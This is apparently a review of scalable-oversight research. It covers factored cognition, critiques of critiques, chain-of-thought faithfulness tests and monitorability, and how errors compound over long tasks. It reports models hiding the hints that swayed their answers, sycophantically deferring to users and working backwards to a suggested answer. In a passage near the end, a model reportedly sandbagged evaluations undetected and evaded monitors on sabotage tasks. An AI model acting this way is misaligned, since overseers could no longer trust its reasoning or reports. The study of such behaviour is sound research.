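Other errors came from context that did not fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Elsewhere the reviewer mentioned that one of them had graduated from college. But quotations were limited to about 200 characters, while a review might have 5,000, and the evidence about the activists' ages was scattered.

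Ought described this problem with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only q and estimates 60% has made no mistake, so better judges would not remove the error. Someone who has read the text must first supply the right context. In a similar case, Wu and colleagues' model summarised an invitation to dance as a marriage proposal.

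Context was also a problem for true claims. Of the 12 true claims that were rejected, six had ambiguous or indirect evidence. For instance, a reviewer might spend a paragraph describing the small humiliations that a film's main character suffers, and the whole paragraph conveys that the film is good although no single sentence does. Mistakes by the experts, such as making a subclaim more specific than necessary, contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections. More careful experts could avoid these mistakes, so we can learn little about factored cognition from them.

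The study had no condition in which a judge saw the whole tree, so its results don't show how much isolation reduced accuracy. The isolation was also imperfect, because many participants judged several steps of the same tree. The researchers asked about this and excluded judgements that participants said had been affected.

Ought also warned against applying the results to other claims. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Such trees are small, so the claims had to stay close to the text. Arguments that require longer inferences might give different results.

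### Would larger trees have worked?

Ought expected larger trees to do better. It wanted depth-5 trees to reliably settle more claims than depth-2 trees, and judges to be able to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. After Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the 2020 study on a forum, a reader there called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments. The two later entries in Ought's list of project resources, both from 2022, are a tutorial and a software library for programs that call language models.

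One defence of factored cognition is that experiments of this size could not have refuted it. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduced a series of posts that studied the hypothesis mathematically. In the comments, someone asked the writer of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised research in the field, whether iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with people. The test was whether people with limited time could solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read.

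According to the reply, a small number of people probably could not do this without additional tricks. Ought had long talked about larger trees, in which software would help divide the questions and would store earlier answers and strategies for reuse. Ought had also chosen experiments whose success would support a case for safety, and had not looked for experiments whose failure would count against factored cognition, according to the same reply.

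The relay's small scale supports this defence. Ought imagines a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If each of those copies can delegate to another 100, the tree has 10,101 workers and takes about 2,500 hours of work on one question. The whole relay had 48 hours for 40 problems. Its players also had to invent their methods as they went, while an automated system could reuse a method that had worked before.

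The defence is less convincing for the film reviews. Their trees were small too, but the errors arose within single steps, and a larger tree helps only if it makes those steps easier to judge. It might help with the Chinese film, where someone could add a subquestion about what exactly the reviewer was glad about. It would help with the activists only if someone thought to ask whether the review mentions their ages elsewhere, and a person who has seen only the two quotations has little reason to ask. More steps would also give judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

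Language models make larger trees practical, but early results with them do not suggest that size is enough. In an automated test with an older model, the research group EleutherAI found that mistakes became more common as depth increased, and suggested that the individual steps had become too complex for the model. Some outputs were also malformed, with unmatched brackets, for example. Wu and colleagues' book summaries were built from far more pieces than any of Ought's trees, but still got lower ratings than the separate tasks. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so neither result shows what a large tree can do today.

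If failures with small trees are weak evidence about large trees, so are successes. A more useful test would measure whether accuracy rises with each added level while every judge sees the same amount of text. The 2020 study included a comparison of this kind, but it had too few levels and too much disagreement among judges to show whether accuracy rises.

### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tried to make judgement easier by giving people more to read instead of less. First, two people answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. A critic then read the question and both answers, assessed them and gave their own answer. Next, another person read all of this, along with a second critique, and assessed the two critiques. More levels can be added in the same way. Wen and colleagues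 expected each level to be easier than the last because the earlier texts would already have identified the important points.

The researchers recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 questions from Chinese examinations. Participants could spend up to 20 minutes on a question at each level. The researchers also compared each critique of critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort, counting every answer and critique as one unit of work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

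| Questions | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote on answers | Vote on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

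Accuracy rose at every level. The researchers added one more level for two subjects, which raised accuracy to 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics. People also became more confident, and they usually took no longer than when they answered the question themselves.

But much of the improvement came from having more people work on the question. Each question accounts for about 1.6 percentage points, and critiques of critiques beat the vote on critiques by more than that only in mathematics and figure reasoning. There was no difference in Chinese reading.

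In the experiment closest to scalable oversight, the same people judged the work of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder questions, which the models answered better than the people did. The models wrote all the answers and critiques up to the last level, where a person gave the final judgement. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of the model outputs the person judged.

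| Questions and model | People alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

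People did much better when they could see the models' work, and in 10 of the 12 comparisons they were more accurate than the outputs they were judging. This is encouraging, because they could not have matched the models unaided. In three of the four cases, however, people judging critiques of critiques, the highest level, were less accurate than people judging critiques, though by only a few questions. Wen and colleagues' claim that judgement keeps getting easier therefore has less support when people oversee models than when they oversee each other.

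In Wen and colleagues' work on critiques of critiques, critics always see the original question and have to answer it, unlike people who answer isolated subquestions. They also have more to read at each level. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about whether people can work well in isolation. The researchers compare the method to debate more than to decomposition, since it doesn't require anyone to solve all the parts of a problem.

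For the stock question with a delivery in 14 calendar days, one person might answer yes because 12.9 is less than 14, while another answers no because the shop is closed at weekends. A critic who reads both explanations can easily see which is right. But if both people forget the weekends, the critic has to notice the mistake with no correct answer to compare it with. Wen and colleagues tested language models as critics. When both answers were wrong, Gemma2 9B found the right answer in 13.6% of cases and Qwen2.5 14B in 1.1%.

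## Whether the answer depends on the reasoning that was checked

An overseer who checks a model's reasoning learns something about its answer only if the reasoning helped produce that answer. A model may reach an answer some other way and then write an argument for it, in which case the overseer is checking text that had no effect on the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

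Reasoning can be faithful without being correct, or the reverse. In the stock question, the comparison of 12.9 days with 14 is wrong, but it is faithful if it is why the model answers yes. A model that answers no because the user seems to expect it may still write a flawless calculation about weekdays. A step checker would reject the comparison and approve the calculation, although only the comparison shows how the model reached its answer.

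Researchers can't yet read a model's full reasoning from its internal state, so most tests change the prompt or the written reasoning and then look at the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information that flows from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, some information reaches the answer from the prompt without passing through the chain of thought. Truncating the reasoning or inserting a mistake tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Adding a biasing hint tests whether something in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

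### Three tests of faithfulness

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. In the truncation test, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four sentences probably did not affect the answer.

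To insert a mistake, the researchers had another model corrupt one sentence of the assistant's reasoning, then let the assistant continue from there. In one question, 30% of an invented population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The assistant multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. After 24% was changed to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the altered sentence.

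The assistant's reliance on its reasoning varied widely between tasks. On three sets of science questions, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. The assistant could answer between 82% and 96% of the science questions without writing out any reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems. The need for reasoning does not fully explain the variation, though. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra. Larger models also tended to rely on their reasoning less than smaller ones, which is a bad sign for oversight of very capable systems.

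Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots, which did not raise accuracy, so the assistant was not just benefiting from extra computation while it wrote. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the assistant was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. *CASE* (2026) also uses truncation and dots, but counts how often the answer changes when dots replace the whole chain of thought.

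Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. The researcher adds a hint to the prompt that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark by the user. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, it has left out something that decided the answer.

All three tests can mislead. A model may have the answer to an easy question from the start and still explain it accurately, so Lanham and colleagues do not treat reasoning written after the fact as necessarily unfaithful. A model may also explicitly correct an inserted mistake, in which case its answer should stay the same. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a more general objection, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

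### The same questions answered in three ways

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used these tests in the closest thing to a direct comparison of chain of thought and decomposition. They tested one model, an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tasks. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain yes-or-no questions that usually require combining several facts. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

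The model answered every question by chain of thought, by chain-of-thought decomposition (subquestions and subanswers in one context) and by factored decomposition. One of the worked examples in the prompt illustrates the three stages of the factored procedure. The question in that example is what the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer is.

1. **Decomposition.** The model sees the question and the answer options and writes a list of subquestions. It asks which player holds the record, who the wife of that player is, and what her maiden name is. The last two contain placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet.
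2. **Answering subquestions.** A new context receives only the subquestion about the record, and the model answers "LeBron James". Back in the decomposition context, the model fills in the name, and another new context receives "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" The two stages alternate until the list is finished. If a subquestion doesn't contain enough information, the model can answer "Unknown".
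3. **Recomposition.** The model receives the original question, the options and all the subquestions with their answers, and picks an option. The prompt describes the subanswers as carefully selected for correctness and tells the model to "defer to them on all matters".

In the results below, the truncation score is higher if the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. The score is the area between the 100% line and a curve showing how often the model already gave that answer after a given share of its reasoning.

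| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition answered about 50 fewer of the 1,200 questions correctly than chain of thought. It still beat answering directly, without reasoning, which got 79.7% right when the prompt included the same example questions. On OpenBookQA, however, it did slightly worse than answering directly, scoring 85.7% against 88.0%. Splitting a question helps little when the model mostly needs to recall one fact.

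### Why mistakes in subanswers had more effect

The researchers inserted mistakes at three randomly chosen places in each piece of reasoning and had the model regenerate everything that followed. In one factored example, the question was whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. When the researchers changed a subanswer to say that spiders do not eat pests, the model's answer changed from yes to no.

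The false claim that seeing the full moon turns people into werewolves was inserted into a model's chain of thought. The model went on to dismiss a supposed link between the full moon and crime and conclude that nothing special happens, so it kept its original, correct answer. A step checker would have rejected the claim about werewolves, even though the answer did not depend on it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two thirds of the corrupted samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If this share was the same for all three methods, the model changed its answer in at most about half of these cases with factored decomposition and about one in seven with chain of thought. Subanswers therefore influenced the final answer much more than ordinary steps did, but errors in them still often left it unchanged.

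The question format accounts for most of the difference on this test, since it raised the share of changed answers from 9.6% to 28.7% within a single context. Giving the subquestions separate contexts added another five points. But with truncation, the question format made almost no difference, and the score rose only when the subquestions had their own contexts.

The instruction to defer complicates both results because only the recomposition prompt contained it. For the other two methods, the researchers only asked the model for the most likely answer given the text above. A model that has just been told that every subanswer is correct will tend to follow a false one. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the contexts, the researchers would have had to include it in the prompts for all three methods.

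It may not matter to an overseer whether the model depends on the subanswers because of an instruction or because of the contexts, as long as it does. But this dependence also means that an error the overseer misses, such as one in the subanswer about spiders, is more likely to affect the final answer under factored decomposition.

### Why the user's suggestion had less effect

In the hint test, the user added that they thought a particular wrong option was correct but were curious to hear the model's view. The researchers looked through the reasoning and never saw the model give this suggestion as a reason for its answer.

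Chain-of-thought decomposition asks subquestions, but the hint still lowered its accuracy by 29.1 points, compared with 21.3 for ordinary chain of thought. Asking subquestions was therefore not enough to resist the hint. Factored decomposition, whose separate contexts are meant to keep the hint away from the subanswers, lost only 9.2 points. The hint appears again during recomposition, which may explain why factored decomposition still lost some accuracy.

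Subtracting these losses from the accuracies without a hint leaves about 65% for chain of thought, 57% for chain-of-thought decomposition and 73% for factored decomposition. Factored decomposition, the least accurate of the three methods without a hint, was therefore the most accurate when the user was wrong.

The sizes of these losses depend on the tasks. On the yes-or-no questions, a wrong suggestion always named the only other option, which probably exaggerated its effect. The instruction to defer may also have helped the model disregard the user during recomposition. The methods hardly differed when the hint was instead that the correct answer in every worked example was option A. Accuracy then fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and 2.8 with chain-of-thought decomposition, and rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, which the researchers attributed to noise.

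Radhakrishnan and colleagues also ran a test in which isolation seemed to help for the wrong reason. Users introduced themselves and their opinions, then asked a question about philosophy, politics or language-processing research. A model that ignored these opinions would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. But the model reasoned about what the user would like to hear, so the influence was visible in its reasoning. Factored decomposition probably did better only because the model failed to include the user's views in its subquestions. The researchers did not count this as evidence of greater faithfulness. If the user's circumstances had been relevant to the question, the same failure would have made the answer worse.

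### Limits of the comparison

The study covers one model from 2023 and four multiple-choice tasks. Every question has an agreed answer, and none takes days of work. The researchers prompted the model but did not train it to split questions. Training might have reduced the loss of accuracy, but they were unsure how it would change the trade-off.

The study also had no step labels or process reward model, and no human overseer used the subanswers to decide whether to accept an answer. It therefore compares two ways of writing reasoning, not the two methods of supervision. Checking the reasoning should be more informative when the answer depends more on it, but the study did not measure how many wrong answers such checks would catch.

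In one of its published samples, the model still chose an answer that none of the subanswers had mentioned. The question asks when you should watch out for vampires, and the best option is that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. According to the subanswers, vampires do not exist in folklore, are active at night, are affected by the moon, and call for caution during a new moon. The model then chose "in dark places", and an overseer who checked only the subanswers could not explain why.

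### Newer evidence on separate contexts

Researchers do not appear to have repeated this three-way comparison on current models. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tests decomposition for another purpose, helping models recognise what they don't know. Its main experiments use human-verified decompositions because those written by weaker models are less reliable.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, come closer by testing separate contexts without splitting the question. They gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt did not mention race or gender. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log odds, where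 0 means that mentioning race or gender made no difference.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A copy of the case without them, in the same context | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' preferences for particular groups, and the redacted copy removed any that the researchers could measure. But each method moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without the information, which suggests that a model cannot reliably act as if it had not read something.

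The researchers then let the model see how a copy of itself had answered the redacted case in a fresh context. The model's answers came closer to the blind answers than with any other method, and it no longer significantly favoured or disfavoured any group. This method didn't split the question into parts, so the improvement can't have come from asking subquestions. This supports the view that factored decomposition resisted the user's suggestion because it used separate contexts.

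Christian and Mazor also tested the models on 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about cleaning. The models always read both sides, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Both models strongly favoured the user. They did so much less when they could see the answer from a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, but they didn't always accept that answer. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer in 83% of cases when it supported the user and 76% when it did not. The researchers conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased, which an overseer could detect by comparing the copy's answer with the final one.

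For most of these results, the researchers wrote the blinded prompts. The models rarely asked a copy about a dispute on their own, and when they did, they often left out necessary information. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model also had trouble writing subquestions that made sense in isolation.

Training the bias out of a model may be harder than keeping the biasing information out of its context. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights that supported deference to the user also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Using a separate context avoids this side effect because the model remains just as responsive to the information in that context.

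### Reasoning models and unmentioned hints

Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models mention hints that change their answers. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, including suggestions from the user and metadata that pointed to an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases in their test where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an overseer should not take length as a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

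Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged suggestions from the user in only 53.9% of cases. These figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

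The overseer also needs access to the model's reasoning, not just its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it showed the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answer would therefore miss the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

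Reasoning can also make an influenced answer look better supported. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that written reasoning reduced six models' deference to the user overall, but when the models did defer, they often justified it with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt said that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal processing showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 and written 0.8 as an intermediate value because it would lead to that answer. A step checker could find out whether 0.8 was right by recalculating it, but would approve the step if they checked only that it led to 4.

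A chain of thought can still affect the answer even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the model. Suppose the user suggests that the shop will run out of stock, and this leads the model to compare 12.9 with 14 without thinking about weekends. The comparison may then produce the answer, even though the model never says why it overlooked the weekends. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar case by applying other tests to reasoning that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. In one test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, and some of it counted as faithful because the answer changed. In the shop example, a step checker could still find the faulty comparison, but would not learn that the user's suggestion had caused it.

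Individual steps can also be unnecessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on sentiment classification and grade-school mathematics. In general-purpose models, steps were necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time. The figure was generally higher for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Low figures are unsurprising on such easy tasks, as Lanham and colleagues' results on science questions had already suggested. But a process reward model does not distinguish unnecessary steps from necessary ones. It may reject a solution because of a false step that the model being checked never used, and a high score for an unused step provides no evidence about the answer.

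### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Overseers may not need a complete account of a model's reasoning if they mainly want to catch dangerous behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons why a model might reveal such behaviour in its chain of thought. It may need to write its reasoning down to complete the task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The tendency is less reliable, because training could remove it or the model could learn to suppress it.

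The need comes from the design of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a Transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. The result can return to the lower layers only as written text, so a long enough sequence of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through the chain of thought. This would explain why Lanham and colleagues' assistant relied on its reasoning for algebra but not for easy science questions. It also suggests that hint tests are weak evidence about hard tasks, since a model can follow a user's suggestion without any written reasoning.

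Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part could stay hidden, and some harmful actions may not require much reasoning. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, fewer tasks will force them to reveal any of it.

Factored decomposition creates a similar bottleneck between contexts, however capable the model is, because a subanswer can reach the recomposition stage only as text. But the recomposing model also has the original question, and if it can answer that question alone, it can ignore the subanswers. This is harder when it lacks information the other contexts had, as in Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's recursive language models, where the main model starts without the full input in its context. Within each subquestion's context, the model's reasoning may be as unfaithful as in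 any chain of thought, and the overseer can avoid relying on it only if the subanswer is easy to check directly.

Many researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness in general. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. A model that writes "Let's hack" before it exploits a flaw in a test is easy to monitor, even if it omits many of its other reasons. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate two aspects of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

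Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability could decline as developers scaled up reinforcement learning or changed the architecture. Rewarding or penalising the chain of thought itself could also reduce monitorability, which is a reason to hide the chain of thought from graders.

The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reports such a decline compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.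 OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning. That inference fits Korbak and colleagues' argument about need.

The model's system card, OpenAI's longer technical report, seems less reassuring about how far the decline extends. According to the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations showed the decrease, and OpenAI tested the model both with and without pressure to evade monitoring. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* (2026) quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease", with lower monitorability at most output lengths. Longer reasoning therefore did not generally restore monitorability.

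Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra with looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more reasoning before they write the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune that this did not necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models no longer had to write down any readable reasoning. If that happened, step-level supervision would have no steps to check. Overseers could still read the questions and answers that pass between separate contexts, but they could not see how the model reached each answer.

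## How cost and error grow with the length of the task

Even if a model's reasoning is readable and its answer depends on that reasoning, someone still has to check it. A longer task means more to check. It also means more chances for the model to make a mistake, and for the checker to miss a mistake or reject a sound step.

### How many checks a task needs

A chain of thought with n steps needs n checks. Any step may rely on any earlier one, so a checker who judges each step separately may have to reread everything before it. For a chain of 81 steps, this means reading 1 + 2 + … + 81 = 3,321 steps in total, counting repeats. A person can avoid this by reading the solution once from start to finish, but then has to remember more and more of it.

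A subquestion tree with three branches per question and a depth of four has 3⁴ = 81 leaves and 121 questions in total. Checking all of it takes 40 more checks than checking an 81-step chain, because the overseer also has to check the recompositions. But each check requires little context. The overseer reads one answer to check a leaf and four to check a recomposition (three subanswers and the answer derived from them), for a total of 81 + 40 × 4 = 241 answers. This count assumes that the subquestions make sense on their own. If each one has to repeat several paragraphs of background, much of the advantage disappears.

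Decomposition limits the size of each check, which can stay the same however long the task is, but it doesn't keep the number of checks small.

Training the model on the results, as in iterated amplification, reduces the number of subquestions below the first question from 120 to three, but the model's answers to those three are only as good as its earlier training.

Overseers can also check a random sample of the answers. If 12 of the 121 answers are wrong, 22 random checks will find at least one of them 92% of the time. If only one is wrong, the same number of checks will find it 18% of the time. Sampling can therefore measure how often a model makes mistakes with few checks, but it is likely to miss a single mistake that changed the final answer.

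### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 pieces and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 100 right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Voting makes errors much less likely. If three copies of the model do each piece and the majority decides, a piece goes wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. This happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. All 100 pieces are then correct about 97% of the time, for three times the work.

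Checkers make mistakes too. If a checker wrongly objects to 2% of sound pieces, a solution with 100 sound pieces gets at least one objection 87% of the time.

| Pieces | All correct, one attempt each | All correct, majority of three | Sound solutions that get an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.7% | 18% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | Almost 100% |

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an objection. Suppose that the checker also misses a fifth of the wrong pieces. If a single objection is enough to reject the whole solution, as in Ought's study of film reviews, only 6% of solutions with 100 pieces are accepted, and 81% of those are entirely correct. If the model instead redoes just the piece the checker objected to until the checker accepts it, every solution is eventually accepted, and the same 81% are entirely correct. The model redoes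 only about three pieces per solution.

Decomposition makes such repairs easier. After correcting a leaf in the tree above, the model has to redo only the four recompositions between that leaf and the final answer, unless other subquestions used the leaf's answer. In a chain of thought, the model may have to redo everything after the corrected step, even if that was only the second step.

### Shared mistakes

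All these figures hold only if mistakes are independent. But copies of one model have the same training and often read the same prompt, so they tend to fail on the same pieces. In the stock question, where a delivery arrives in 14 calendar days, three copies that all overlook weekends will vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

A few such pieces undo much of the benefit of voting. Suppose the model always fails on one piece in a thousand, and independent errors bring its total error rate to 1%. A majority vote of three then gets all 100 pieces right 88% of the time, compared with 97% if all the errors were independent, and adding more votes could not raise the 88% much above 90%.

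Mistakes can also cluster in a few solutions, which leaves more solutions entirely correct than if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly. If a model misreads one problem in a hundred and gets every piece of it wrong, but makes no other mistakes, its error rate per piece is still 1%, yet 99% of its solutions are entirely correct. An overseer therefore can't calculate how many whole solutions are correct from the error rate per piece alone.

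Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how much correlated samples are worth. If the outcomes of W samples have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as precise as averaging

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten samples are worth 3.6 independent ones and 500 are worth 5.0. The value can never exceed 1/ρ. For a language model's solutions to grade-school problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and even large numbers of samples were worth only about two independent ones.

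Monte Carlo step labels come from repeated continuations of one unfinished solution, so every continuation starts with any mistakes already in that solution. Sampling more continuations gives a more precise estimate of the success rate from that point, but a developer who wants to know whether a kind of step is generally sound will learn more from new problems.

### Learning from outcomes alone

Developers would not need step labels for training if a model could learn as much from final results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares how much data the two kinds of feedback require. It considers tasks with H steps, each of which earns a reward. Step-level supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total.

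Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then uses these estimates in place of step labels. They prove a bound on how wrong the estimates can be about the average total of a new policy, meaning a new rule for choosing steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most proportional to

√(H³ · C · log(M/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of solutions in the data, M is the number of reward functions considered, and C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. If C stays the same, a task with twice as many steps needs at most eight times as much data for the same guarantee. In this sense, Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step-level supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. Those factors can still be large, since going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the data in the bound by a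 thousand.

The result also depends heavily on C, which is the largest ratio, across all states and steps, between how often the new policy takes a step in a state and how often the data contain that step in that state. Suppose the data come from a model that chooses at random between two options at each of 20 steps, while the new model always picks the first. If the state records only which step the model has reached, every choice the new model makes is twice as common in its work as in the data, so C is 2. If the state records all earlier choices, only one random solution in 2²⁰ matches the new model's, so C is about a million.

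A chain of thought resembles the second case, because the model chooses each step after reading all the previous ones. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that add tokens to a growing text. In such models, the last state contains the whole solution, so covering it means covering entire solutions.

An estimate can overrate one step, underrate another and still get a solution's total right. If different solutions pass through the same states, a developer can still use such estimates to compare complete solutions correctly. Suppose that solutions reach a state by route A or B and leave it by route C or D. If the estimates match the totals for all four combinations, then overrating A requires underrating both C and D by the same amount, and so overrating B by that amount too. The totals are still right, but the estimates for the individual steps are wrong, so the theorem does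 not guarantee that anyone can locate a bad step.

Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards based on continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's. They prove that a developer can safely reward the change in the success rate that a step causes, which they call its advantage, but that rewarding the success rate itself can favour worse solutions. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time from the start of a problem. On one route, the first step raises this to 80% and the second leaves it there. On another, the first step lowers it to 50%, because the model usually has trouble with what comes next, but a good second step raises it to 100%. Adding up the success rates after each step gives 1.6 for the first route and 1.5 for the second. Adding up the changes gives 0.2 and 0.4, which correctly favours the route that always succeeds.

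### How far back an outcome can reveal an error

Emadi asks how many final results it would take to tell whether a particular step was good or bad. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each further step has a 5% chance of switching it. After 20 steps, a solution that started on track is on track 56% of the time, compared with 44% for one that started off track. After 50 steps, the figures are 50.3% and 49.7%, and telling the two apart would take at least tens of thousands of results.

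In general, if each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between a good step and a bad one, distinguishing them after d more steps requires at least

N ≥ (1 − ε)² / (ηᵈ · Δ²)

results, where Δ² is the size of the difference immediately after the step and ε is the error the overseer will tolerate. Because ηᵈ shrinks exponentially, the data requirement grows exponentially with d. For a fixed amount of data, outcomes can reveal something about a step only if it lies within about ln(NΔ²) / ln(1/η) steps of the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon.

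With a million results, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the critical horizon is about 110 steps. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps. If η is 0.7 instead, the horizon falls to 32 steps.

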